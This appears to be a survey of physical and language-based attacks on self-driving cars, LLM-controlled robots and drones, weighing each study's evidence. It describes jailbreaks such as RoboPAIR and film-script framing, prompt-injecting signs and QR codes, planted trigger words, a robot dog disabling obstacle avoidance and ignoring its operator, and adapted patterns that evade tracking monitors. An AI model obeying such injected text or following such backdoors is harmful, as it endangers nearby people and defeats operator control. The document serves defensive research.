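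*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (2026) describes an attack that needs far less access. According to the survey, the attacker only has to get a phrase of one to five tokens into the robot's audio channel. The phrase sounds like a plausible safety warning, so the language model controlling the robot stops it, as it was trained to do for safety. The highest success rate was 98.3%, which isn't comparable with FreezeVLA's average, but the result is worrying because the attack needs so little access. More computing would not obviously help, since the robot already interprets the words correctly and lacks only a way to identify who said them.

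### Full access and ideal conditions

Tests like these cost little and injure no one. Researchers can attack the same simulated car 80 times, repeat each scene without the attack and record everything the software did. This often makes the comparison clearer than in a road test. If the car crashes in 76 of 80 runs with the attack and in none without it, chance is not a plausible explanation.

The attacker in these tests usually has extensive access. In TrackFlood, the attacker changes the pixels after they leave the camera, for example through a compromised camera driver. Someone with that much control could cause a longer delay by holding back the images, without any optimisation. The altered images are useful mainly to an attacker who wants the delay to look like ordinary computer slowness, or who can place the same pattern in front of the camera. Researchers need separate tests with real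 cameras, distances and weather to show that a pattern placed there would work.

Ordinary image processing can destroy a faint pattern. In the independent test of NMS attacks, JPEG compression, which many cameras already apply, returned the number of boxes to normal for three of the four attacks on one detector, but it worked less well on another. This protection may fail when attackers plan for it. In the GateDrain study, attackers who did so defeated all twelve image-processing defences, including JPEG compression.

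Simulated machines often lack the backup systems of real ones. The car in the Pix2seq study had no independent emergency brake for when the detector fell behind. It relied on the attacked detector to locate other vehicles and got only their distance from the simulator. A radar that triggers the brakes directly could have prevented some of the 40 collisions. SlowTrack's average crash rate applies to one driving program in two scenarios, and a different fallback could turn many of the crashes into sudden stops.

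Some simplifications favour the defender instead. A simulator that pauses between actions, like the household one described earlier, cannot show the effect of a delay. The TrackFlood tests ran an Orin at a fixed high speed and left out the time for preparing images. With one of the faster detectors and a tracker called OC-SORT, 99% of attacked images took no more than about 26 ms, inside the 33 ms deadline. Losing a quarter of the chip's speed would push the slowest of these images past the deadline, and a hot chip can lose much more than that.

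## Attacks tested on real cars

An attacker who wants to fool a real car without breaking into its network has to put something in front of its sensors, such as a printed pattern, a lamp or a laser. Researchers have tried this with filmed cars, with moving cars targeted by lasers on closed roads, and with production models that drove past altered signs.

### Patches and lights aimed at cameras

A printed adversarial patch exploits the learned component that interprets the camera's images, while the camera itself works normally. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The altered speed-limit signs consistently misled a car in real driving, although the researchers had no access to the system's model. Patches on the road surface can also mislead lane centring, the function that keeps a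 car between its lane markings. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an attack that made lane-centring systems steer out of the lane before a driver could react.

Attackers can use light to corrupt a camera's image. Many cameras register near-infrared light, which people can't see, and *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) used it to make sign classifiers confuse one sign with another. Making them mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign was hardest, probably because the two look so different. Other cameras combine several exposures into one picture to handle strong contrast. *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight* (Laskov, 2026) describes research in which a rapidly pulsing torch made the combined picture too dark, too bright or distorted.

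Stereo cameras have a different weakness. They find the same point in two images taken side by side and calculate its distance as

*Z* = *fB*/*s*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the cameras and *s* the shift of the point between the images. A repeating pattern offers several points that look alike. If the true shift is 20 pixels but the software matches the wrong stripe and measures 10, the object seems twice as far away. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can cause errors of this type in both conventional algorithms and AI models.

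Ordinary lights can also confuse a detector with no attacker present. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a white Honda Civic with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The Civic's blue and red emergency lights were off for 15 seconds and flashed for the next 15. The researchers ran open object detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights flashing, the scores fluctuated, and in three detectors they fell below 0.4. Detectors discard objects that score below a set threshold, so the Civic could disappear from their output. The effect was strongest in the dark, and it also appeared in video from six other commercial driver-assistance cameras.

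Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detector, so the experiment doesn't show that a Tesla would miss the Civic. They were looking for a technical factor behind 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Driver distraction is a known primary cause of those crashes, but the US road-safety regulator told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights.

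Researchers have not yet tested attacks on full-size cars driven by networks that turn images directly into a driving path. On one recorded drive, a patch in *Off the Rails* (2026) raised a network's collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3%, but never made the network plan a path off the road. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a vehicle that shows changing patches to the car behind it to lead that car to a destination the attacker chooses. The attack worked on 34 of 39 routes in a simulator, and the researchers also tried it on a small model car.

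### False echoes aimed at lidar

A lidar fires short laser pulses and times their echoes. If an echo returns after a time *t*, the object is at a distance

*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light. An echo after 200 billionths of a second means an object 30 m away. As *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains, a basic receiver can't distinguish a real echo from any other light that arrives while it is listening. A well-timed pulse from an attacker's laser therefore creates a point where there is nothing. A flood of pulses can mask the real echoes and hide an object.

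To make a lidar detect an object that isn't there, an attacker has to know when the lidar will fire. Many newer lidars vary their firing times at random. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in pairs, varying the gap between the two pulses, and rejecting echoes with the wrong gap. Manufacturers introduced both features to keep nearby lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also hinder attackers.

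Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidars, including several newer ones. Their equipment could inject more than 6,000 false points, compared with about 200 in earlier work. But they could arrange the points in a chosen shape only on the older VLP-16, which nearly all earlier studies had used. Hiding objects doesn't require precise timing and still worked on newer lidars, though fingerprinting greatly weakened it. The attack range was at most 10 m.

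In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, much the same team, then tested the attack on a private road. They built a roadside device that could follow a lidar on the roof of a moving car from 110 m away. A human drove the car towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, four times at each of six speeds up to 60 km/h. The researchers ran an object detector on the lidar data and counted how often it missed the pedestrian. They used the flooding attack on one newer lidar, the Livox Horizon, and a modified attack on the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting. The table shows the share of missed detections at 60 km/h.

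| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attacked | AT128, no attack | AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The Horizon result is strong. A car needs about 20 m to brake from 60 km/h, not counting latency. If a pedestrian first appears in the data at 20 m and the software takes 300 ms to respond, the car is still travelling at about 30 km/h when it reaches them.

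The AT128 result is weaker than it looks. At 20 to 30 m, the shortest distance from which the car could still have stopped, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. The percentages are also rough, because four passes at 60 km/h give only about 24 scans for each 10 m of road if the lidar scans ten times a second.

Software did not control the car in either test. To test a vehicle under software control, Sato and colleagues used a small experimental one with an older lidar, running the open-source driving program Autoware. It stopped 7 m short of an inflatable dummy car when there was no attack, but drove into the dummy at up to 5 km/h under attack. In another test, a false wall made it stop from 15 km/h and remain stopped. The paper does not give the number of runs for these tests. The vehicle's detector grouped nearby points by a fixed rule and had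 no learned component, so the attack doesn't depend on a flaw in a trained model.

Many self-driving cars also use lidar to locate themselves, by matching each scan with a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports attacks on ground vehicles that shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 m, which is wider than a typical lane, with all three matching programs tested. Such attacks often failed in places with many landmarks, such as city streets. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues raised the success rate there by changing the false points in the scan over time.

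Some attacks on lidar need no laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect the beam, which can create a phantom obstacle or hide a real one. It measured the effect in controlled experiments, then its consequences for driving in a simulator. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) disturbed the sensor with electromagnetic interference. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes a special tape that an attacker sticks over the lidar or camera, so the attacker needs access to the parked car.

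### Patches tested on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide a traffic sign from a car. They borrowed or rented four commercially available models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. By agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which result belongs to which car.

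Carmakers keep their sign-recognition models secret, so the researchers optimised each sticker against an open detector and tested whether it also worked on the cars. They did this with two detectors, producing two versions of each attack. The signs stood on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, and each car approached from about 50 m away at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

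Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, giving five car-sign pairs. The researchers tested six stickers on each pair and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The attack failed in all three runs for 28 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, a success rate of 6.7%. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car.

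In the original papers, the stickers worked on unfamiliar laboratory models 51.6% of the time on average, almost eight times as often. The original scores also didn't predict which attack would do best. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed in all 30 of its runs, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

Three runs of each combination are too few to estimate success rates precisely. By the usual 95% standard, three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with one as low as 37%. The researchers point out that results never varied within a combination, and that 30 runs of each would have taken long enough for the light to change. They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is probably too high, because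 it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

### How remembering a sign changes the result

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still treated the sign as being there. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

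A sticker that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, because a single moment of recognition is enough. A fake sign has to work only once. Suppose the approach consists of *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack has a probability *x* of working in each. The chances of success over the whole approach are then

hiding a sign: *x*<sup>*m*</sup>

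showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With *x* = 50% and *m* = 5, an attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of showing a fake one. Tests that average over single images would give both attacks a 50% success rate.

The researchers used a more general version of this formula to reassess the published attacks. One sticker hid a stop sign from the model it was made for in 57% of images on average, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 m away. Its estimated success rate over a whole approach was 6.6%. The formula treats the stretches of the approach as independent, so it underestimates the success rate if a sticker that works at 20 m usually works at 15 m too.

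The formula also suggests that the car-park test was unusually difficult for the attacker. If a car travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to memorise a sign, an approach of length *d* contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) stretches. For *d* = 50 m and *t* = 1 s, that is about 22 stretches at 5 mph but fewer than four at 30 mph. A sticker that works 90% of the time in each stretch would then succeed in 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The estimate ignores motion blur and other effects of speed, but an attack's failure at 5 mph is weak evidence that the car would be safe from it at 30 mph.

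Memory can't fully explain the low success rate. All 18 attacks failed on the one car that didn't keep detected signs in memory, and the only car on which the stickers worked did keep them. Differences between the carmakers' models and the open detectors probably matter too.

Wang and colleagues predicted from calculations that showing a fake sign is easier than hiding a real one, but they tested only hiding attacks on the cars. For the calculations, they tried two attacks from the same earlier paper on six detectors that the attacks were not made for. The estimated success rate over a car's whole approach to the sign was 12% for hiding a stop sign and 64% for showing a fake one. Fake signs that people don't notice are harder to make. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that an earlier method for producing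 natural-looking ones succeeded only 15.3% of the time. A driver who sees a wrong speed limit on the dashboard can ignore it, but a car that adjusts its speed automatically may brake or accelerate.

### What fusion, tracking and maps cost each side

According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only if the attack continues without a break at close range and the car's sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, gives the lidar more weight than the others. Sato and colleagues note that lidars interfere with each other when they scan the same area, so each area usually has only one. A second lidar may therefore add little protection. A radar or camera is harder to fool with the equipment used against lidar, but driverless cars currently rely heavily on lidar.

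Matching 50 objects detected by a camera with 50 detected by a lidar takes at most 2,500 comparisons, so most of the computation that fusion adds comes from running a second detector. If the camera and lidar detectors each need 30 ms and run one after the other on one chip, the second adds 30 ms of latency, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 42 cm.

A cheaper check uses sensors the car already has. Nagata and colleagues compare the position from the lidar with one calculated from the car's measured accelerations and turns, which laser light can't alter. Their defence detected the attacks on localisation and limited the resulting error. Positions calculated this way drift over time, so they are more suitable for short checks than for tracking the car over a long drive.

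Tracking forces an attacker to keep an attack going over many images, and normally takes only a few milliseconds. But it can't restore an object that the car has never detected. In the tests with the Livox Horizon, the pedestrian was already missing from the detector's output at 70 m, so a tracker would have had no earlier detection to use. Tracking also didn't eliminate the effect of emergency lights in the PaniCar study. It can also make a false signal more convincing. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a vehicle with a fixed pattern that looks different from each angle. As the car behind moves, its detector's estimate of the vehicle's position gradually drifts from the true position. The tracker and prediction software treat this shift as the vehicle cutting in, and the car behind brakes.

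A car can look up a stop sign at a junction on a map even if its camera misses the sign. The lookup takes very little computing, and an attacker would also have to falsify the car's position or the map. But maps omit temporary signs and go out of date, so a car can't safely ignore every sign that isn't on its map. Wang and colleagues found 13 brands that offer camera-based sign recognition, and 12 of them gave no indication that they combine it with other data. The signs in the car-park test weren't on any map, so map data could not have caused the attacks to fail.

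Repairing sensor data takes more computing than checking it. Feldman and colleagues found that existing glare-removal programs improved the image but were too slow for driving and hardly helped the detectors. One version of their own method raised a detector's average confidence by 42% and its latency by about a quarter. For a detector that takes 40 ms, that adds about 10 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 cm.

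Detecting that a lidar has been flooded is much easier than recovering the hidden scene. Sato and colleagues say the random pattern of points is distinctive and suggest that the car slow down when it appears. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the finished points no longer contain enough information to recover the scene, so its method uses the full light signal that the receiver recorded. The secure lidar chip mentioned earlier does its checking inside the sensor. It changes its fingerprint at random for every shot, so even an attacker who knows the design can't predict the next one.

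### From the test track to public roads

A track test can prove that an attack is physically possible at a given speed and distance. Lidar tests have shown that an attacker who knows the sensor's height can aim at a small sensor on a car moving at 60 km/h on a flat, straight road. Track tests can't show how often the attack would work in rain, on a bend, or in traffic, where other vehicles may block the beam. The high-speed lidar tests also left out the planner and the brakes, which the researchers included only in tests at walking pace or a little faster.

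An attack that works on a single component may not affect the whole car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time, yet had no effect on the car once tracking, planning and control were running. Automatic emergency braking and an alert driver can also prevent a crash. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) includes both in simulator tests of openpilot, a driver-assistance program used in real cars.

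The gap between success rates in the laboratory and on production cars varies by attack. The success rate of stickers that hide signs fell by almost nine-tenths when researchers tried them on production cars. Fake signs might lose less, because they have to fool a car that remembers signs only once. Lidar attacks have become more effective outdoors as the equipment has improved, with their range growing from 10 m to 110 m.

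The largest gap in the evidence is that no published study appears to have tried these attacks on a robotaxi in service, where there is no driver to take over. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to using their device on public roads, though it is expensive, and they say robotaxis such as Waymo's may have countermeasures. Before publishing, they warned companies that use lidar in automated cars.

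## Attacks tested on real robots and drones

Many robots take orders in ordinary language, which gives attackers an opening they don't have with a car steered by a neural network. They can word a command so that the robot makes a harmful movement, or place text where its camera will see it. Researchers have tried this on robot dogs, wheeled robots and robot arms, and have attacked drones through their cameras and satellite receivers. Some of these tests used a counted number of trials, while others were staged demonstrations, which show that an attack can work but not how often it does.

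### Three routes to a model that takes instructions

A language model processes everything it receives as one sequence. The manufacturer's standing instructions, the owner's order and the words on a poster in the camera's view can all end up in that sequence, and nothing reliably marks who wrote which part.

Developers train a model on examples of harmful requests, and the model becomes good at refusing requests that resemble them. To jailbreak the model, an attacker looks for a way to describe the same harmful act that doesn't resemble those examples. This is easier with robots than with chatbots, because most robot movements are harmless in themselves. For example, walking forward one metre is dangerous only if somebody is in the way.

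In scene prompt injection, the attacker's text enters through the robot's camera, so the attacker doesn't have to address the robot. The model can't simply ignore all writing, because a useful robot has to read signs. A delivery robot, for example, needs to heed a warning about a wet floor.

Hidden triggers are a form of the backdoors described earlier. An attacker can plant one that responds to an unusual word by adding training examples in which that word leads to a harmful plan. Li and colleagues point out that developers often train robots on demonstrations from many sources, which the developers may not have vetted. One widely used collection combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions.

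### RoboPAIR

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, the first automated jailbreak designed for robots. One language model writes a request and the robot's model answers. Two more models score the answer, one for how harmful it is and the other for whether the robot could carry it out. The first model uses the scores to improve its request, for up to ten rounds.

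For each of three systems, the researchers chose seven harmful actions, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each action five times. They also tested a much simpler method, in which they repeated a refused request with fewer details.

| System | Direct request | Asking again with fewer details | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, an NVIDIA driving model | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
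| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog with GPT-3.5 | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The Go2 result is the strongest because the researchers counted a success only if the robot physically performed the action. Dolphins wrote driving plans for short video clips and did not control a car. With 35 successes in 35 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 90% at the usual 95% confidence level. But the attempts covered only seven actions per system, so they are weaker evidence about other actions.

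An older jailbreak designed for chatbots succeeded in only 5 to 17 of 35 attempts. It often produced general information, or commands the robot didn't support. These failures gave the robots some accidental protection, which disappeared once attackers adapted the jailbreak to the robots' commands.

Robey and colleagues also got the Go2's model to switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance. A safety filter would give little protection if the model it checks could turn it off in the same way.

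### What newer models and guardrails changed

The models in these tests are now old, and some newer ones resist jailbreaks much better. In the test mentioned earlier, only 0.5% of the jailbreak prompts worked on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Repeated attempts are still a threat, because if each had an independent 0.5% chance of working, 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. But in a test on real robot arms, other recent models rarely refused even openly hazardous tasks. None of these tests repeated RoboPAIR's attempts on the same robots, so they don't show how far its success rate would fall today.

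External guardrails help too, although the strictest one in the household benchmark also stopped most harmless work. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots need several layers of guardrails that take the surroundings into account. Barez, who co-wrote that paper, argues in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that some of these layers should work even when the AI model is wrong. His examples are zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake.

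Barez also describes tests in which robots refused direct orders but obeyed when the request was part of a film script. One involved a robot dog and an explosive device. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* attributes a similar example to earlier research that the 2026 paper cites. These accounts therefore appear to retell the 2024 experiments rather than provide separate evidence about newer models.

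### Signs that give orders

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested scene prompt injection on three tasks. One drone had to pick a safe roof for an emergency landing, another had to find a particular police car, and a self-driving car had to choose its next action in traffic. The attack software searched for signs that worked across many images of a scene, because an attacker can't know which image the camera will capture. The attacker knew the machine's task and standing instructions but had no access to the model's parameters.

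The table shows how often two models gave the answer the attacker wanted on images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, made many of these errors without any attack. In the driving task, the sign raised its error rate by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think the signs worked better on GPT-4o because it reads text better. The more capable model was easier to attack here, so replacing a small onboard model with a stronger one wouldn't necessarily make a machine safer.

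The researchers also ran the landing task as a full simulated flight, in which the view changed as the drone moved. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it went to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when a sign was present.

The physical test used printed signs and a small robot car in a university corridor. A second robot car blocked the way, so the first car should have stopped. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly output a command to proceed 4% of the time. This rose to 88% with a sign on the second car and 93% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with a sign on the second car and 42% with a sign beside it.

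These percentages appear to count answers to individual camera photos, not completed drives. If the car had to get the wrong answer five times in a row before it hit the obstacle, and the answers were independent, a rate of 88% per photo would lead to a collision in about 52% of drives, and a rate of 54% in only 5%. The true collision rates would probably be higher, since a sign that works in one photo is likely to work in the next.

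GPT-4o's written explanations show that it had read the scene correctly. In one example it identified the car ahead and mentioned the risk of a collision, but told the robot to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. A distance sensor that stops the robot before any obstacle would have prevented that collision without interpreting the sign. It wouldn't help the drone looking for a police car, because its error is following the wrong car.

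Burbano and colleagues doubt that authenticating instructions would work in public places, where a machine may have to obey a stranger directing traffic. Removing all text from the images would also hide legitimate signs. They conclude that the machine has to judge whether an instruction fits its situation and task. Semantic guardrails take the most time to make this kind of judgement.

### Robot dogs on stage in 2026

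Two public demonstrations in 2026 used newer models. At the Black Hat security conference in August, a team called BT6 made a Unitree Go2 behave aggressively using only input to its camera and microphone. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the robot used two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER. In one demonstration, spoken phrases near the robot changed its behaviour. In another, a QR code carried an instruction to run up to a person and jump.

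BT6 also reported that text or speech from the surroundings sometimes made the robot ignore or delay its operator's later commands. An operator who sees the robot misbehave may then be unable to stop it by voice, which is more worrying than a single wrong movement. The team found a command for disabling obstacle avoidance in the Go2's firmware, two years after the RoboPAIR study had shown how dangerous such a command was. Antipov does not report the number of attempts for any of these demonstrations.

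The security firm VicOne demonstrated its attack on a robot dog at the CYBERSEC conference in Taiwan. According to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, VicOne had trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model to make the robot take up a fighting pose when shown a picture of a boxer and make a heart shape when shown a picture of a smiling woman. A researcher then laid a conference flyer with prominent words about combat over the picture of the woman, and the robot threw a punch.

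The flyer only made the robot switch between two responses that VicOne had trained, so it didn't produce a new harmful action. The flyer may also have hidden part of the picture. A fairer test would have shown the robot many flyers, including some with neutral text, and counted the punches.

### A trigger hidden in training

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) examines hidden triggers in robots that share one general language model on a server. Each robot adapts that model to its own work with a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers added to every request. An attacker can plant a trigger by supplying some of the soft prompt's training data, or by training it for the manufacturer, without touching the shared model or the robot.

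The researchers tested seven language models with two trigger words each. When an instruction contained a trigger, the models wrote the full harmful plan 97% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of their plans were safe. The researchers also tested five of the compromised models in a household simulator, where they did slightly better on average at ordinary tasks than the clean versions, so their performance would not have made an owner suspicious.

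A deliberate search could still find the triggers. In models with ten triggers, a random word set off the harmful plan in up to 2.5% of cases. If these cases were independent, a tester who added a random word to each of 100 instructions would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one harmful plan. The hand-picked triggers used in earlier attacks were much easier to find, because random words set off the harmful plan up to 72% of the time.

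The team also used a compromised model to control a real robot arm, which made a cutting motion on a toy hand with a toy knife. This part was a demonstration, and *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows one harmful plan and one harmless plan on the real robot. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports that the team presented the attack and a defence at the 2026 robotics conference IROS. The trigger works only if someone has already compromised the robot's model. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, argues in Patel (2026), *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, that this is realistic because many robot makers use models that others have trained.

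### PROTEA, a detector for harmful plans

A defence against hidden triggers has to check the plan, because the instruction alone would look like a normal request with an odd word in it. The Binghamton University team that developed MuTRAP also built such a defence, described in *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026). PROTEA uses a separate language model to check the plan step by step. It leaves out objects that play no part in the plan and records what has happened to the others. If a robot puts medicine in a box and later throws the box away, the second step looks harmless without a record of what the box contains.

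To test PROTEA, the researchers inserted harmful steps into ordinary household plans. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method, in which a language model reads the whole plan at once. With the simpler method, Grok-3-mini caught 96% of the harmful plans, and 7% of its alarms were false. With PROTEA, it caught about as many, but 31% of its alarms were false. Two OpenAI models also raised more false alarms with PROTEA and caught no more harmful plans. They were more likely to flag an action when they checked it on its own, and treated a step towards a bin as a sign that the robot was about to throw something valuable away.

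PROTEA did help three models that had performed poorly with the simpler method of reading each plan whole. One of them, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters and could fit on a large onboard computer, but it caught only 51% of harmful plans with the simpler method. Mixtral-8x22B, which is about ten times as large, caught 53%. The researchers suspect that safety training and practice in step-by-step reasoning matter more than size. If so, a small model with the right training might be able to catch harmful plans while running on board.

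The share of false alarms would be far higher in a real home, where attacks are rare. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful, and a guardrail catches 95% of harmful plans but also flags 5% of harmless ones. It would raise about 51 alarms per 1,000 plans, and about 50 of them would be false.

Altaweel and colleagues give no running times. PROTEA needs one call to a language model to judge each step and another to update its record, or about 20 calls for a ten-step plan. Those calls would take about a minute at the 3 s per call that another study measured over the internet. A robot could check each step while carrying out the one before, if every step takes at least as long as a check. The tests did not include plans from MuTRAP or attackers who knew how PROTEA works.

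### Drones that follow a person

Some camera drones automatically follow a person, for filming or police work. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked these drones with a printed umbrella that the person being followed opens towards the drone.

The attack exploits the way these drones keep their distance. Tracking software draws a box around the person, and the drone flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. A person of height *H* at distance *Z* appears in the image with height

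*h* = *fH*/*Z*

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the pattern makes the tracker draw a box with only a fraction *r* of the correct height, the drone reacts as if the person were moving away, and approaches until the distance is *rZ*. With *r* = 0.5, a drone that should stay 10 m away comes within 5 m. The most effective patterns shrink the box further as the drone approaches, so it keeps coming. At 9 m it is within range of a net gun, and at half a metre it can hit the umbrella.

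Xie and colleagues built a drone with tracking models they knew in full and pulled it dangerously close in every flight. They then attacked three commercial drones without access to the software: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1. These demonstrations ended with the drones captured or crashed. The researchers note that the person with the umbrella might be a stalking victim rather than a criminal.

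The success on commercial drones is surprising because the patterns transferred poorly between models in tests on recorded video. On a strict scale that averages over many thresholds, patterns that progressively shrink the box scored 54% against the models they were made for and 4% against others. Simpler patterns that resembled a standing person scored 13% against other models. A pattern evidently doesn't need a high score on this scale to pull a drone closer.

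The researchers also tested defences that look for inconsistent tracking. PercepGuard, which checks whether the box moves like a pedestrian, raised an alarm in 61% of cases under the original attack. After the researchers adapted the pattern to avoid detection, the rate fell to 3%. VOGUES, which also checks the person's posture, still raised an alarm in 52% of cases, but it is of little use because it did so more often, in 66% of cases, for an ordinary umbrella. Adapting the patterns reduced the attack's effectiveness by at most about 10 percentage points with any tracking model.

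In principle, a drone could check its distance from a person without using the size of the box. Over flat ground, a drone at height *a* that sees the person at an angle *θ* below the horizontal is *a*/tan *θ* away horizontally. At a height of 5 m and an angle of 30°, that is 8.7 m. This calculation takes microseconds, and shrinking the box barely affects it if the box stays centred on the person. It would be less accurate over hills.

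### False satellite positions

An attacker can fool a drone's satellite receiver without attacking any learned component. In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas at Austin tested this at White Sands in New Mexico, on a small helicopter drone hovering under automatic control. From several hundred metres away, they transmitted false GPS signals that made the drone appear to be rising. The autopilot descended to compensate, and a safety pilot took over to prevent a crash. The test showed that an outsider could control a drone's movements this way, but it involved only one type of aircraft and didn't measure a success rate.

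Comparing the drone's position from satellite navigation with its motion sensors takes almost no computing, but it detects only fast changes. If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the position calculated from it is wrong by *bt*²/2 after a time *t*. With an error of 0.05 m/s², which is plausible for a cheap sensor, that is 2.5 m after 10 s and 90 m after a minute. An attacker who shifts the satellite-navigation position slowly enough can stay within this error and avoid detection. A better motion sensor or a camera that recognises the ground below would help, but a faster computer wouldn't.

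### Where the models ran

Where the model runs determines which guardrails are possible. If it runs on a server, a large semantic guardrail can run beside it without using the robot's memory or battery.

| Test | Type of evidence | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| RoboPAIR, Jackal and Go2 | counted attempts | server |
| RoboPAIR, Dolphins | counted plans, no vehicle | not in a vehicle |
| CHAI, robot car | counted answers to photos | server (GPT-4o); local computer (InternVL) |
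| BT6, robot dog | staged demonstration | not reported, probably a server |
| VicOne, robot dog | staged demonstration | not reported |
| MuTRAP | counted plans; demonstration on a robot arm | server, with a small tuned part for each robot |
| FlyTrap | counted flights with a self-built drone; demonstrations on three commercial drones | on board in the commercial drones |
| White Sands, helicopter drone | controlled test on one aircraft | on board, no learned component |

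A lack of onboard computing can't explain why most of the attacks through language worked. The Go2 in the RoboPAIR study sent each spoken order to a server and waited for the answer, so a guardrail on the server that added half a second would hardly have mattered. The makers of these systems could have added a guardrail, but they either hadn't or had relied on the model's own training to make it refuse harmful orders.

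This may change as models move on board. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) notes that InternVL, unlike GPT-4o, can run on a machine's own hardware. Its 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB at 16 bits each, and a Jetson AGX Orin needs at least 78 ms to read them for each output token, even without a guardrail competing for memory bandwidth. Attackers have already reached onboard models. Chaos Computer Club's *Skynet Starter Kit*, a December 2025 talk, describes a jailbreak of the language-model agent inside a Unitree humanoid.

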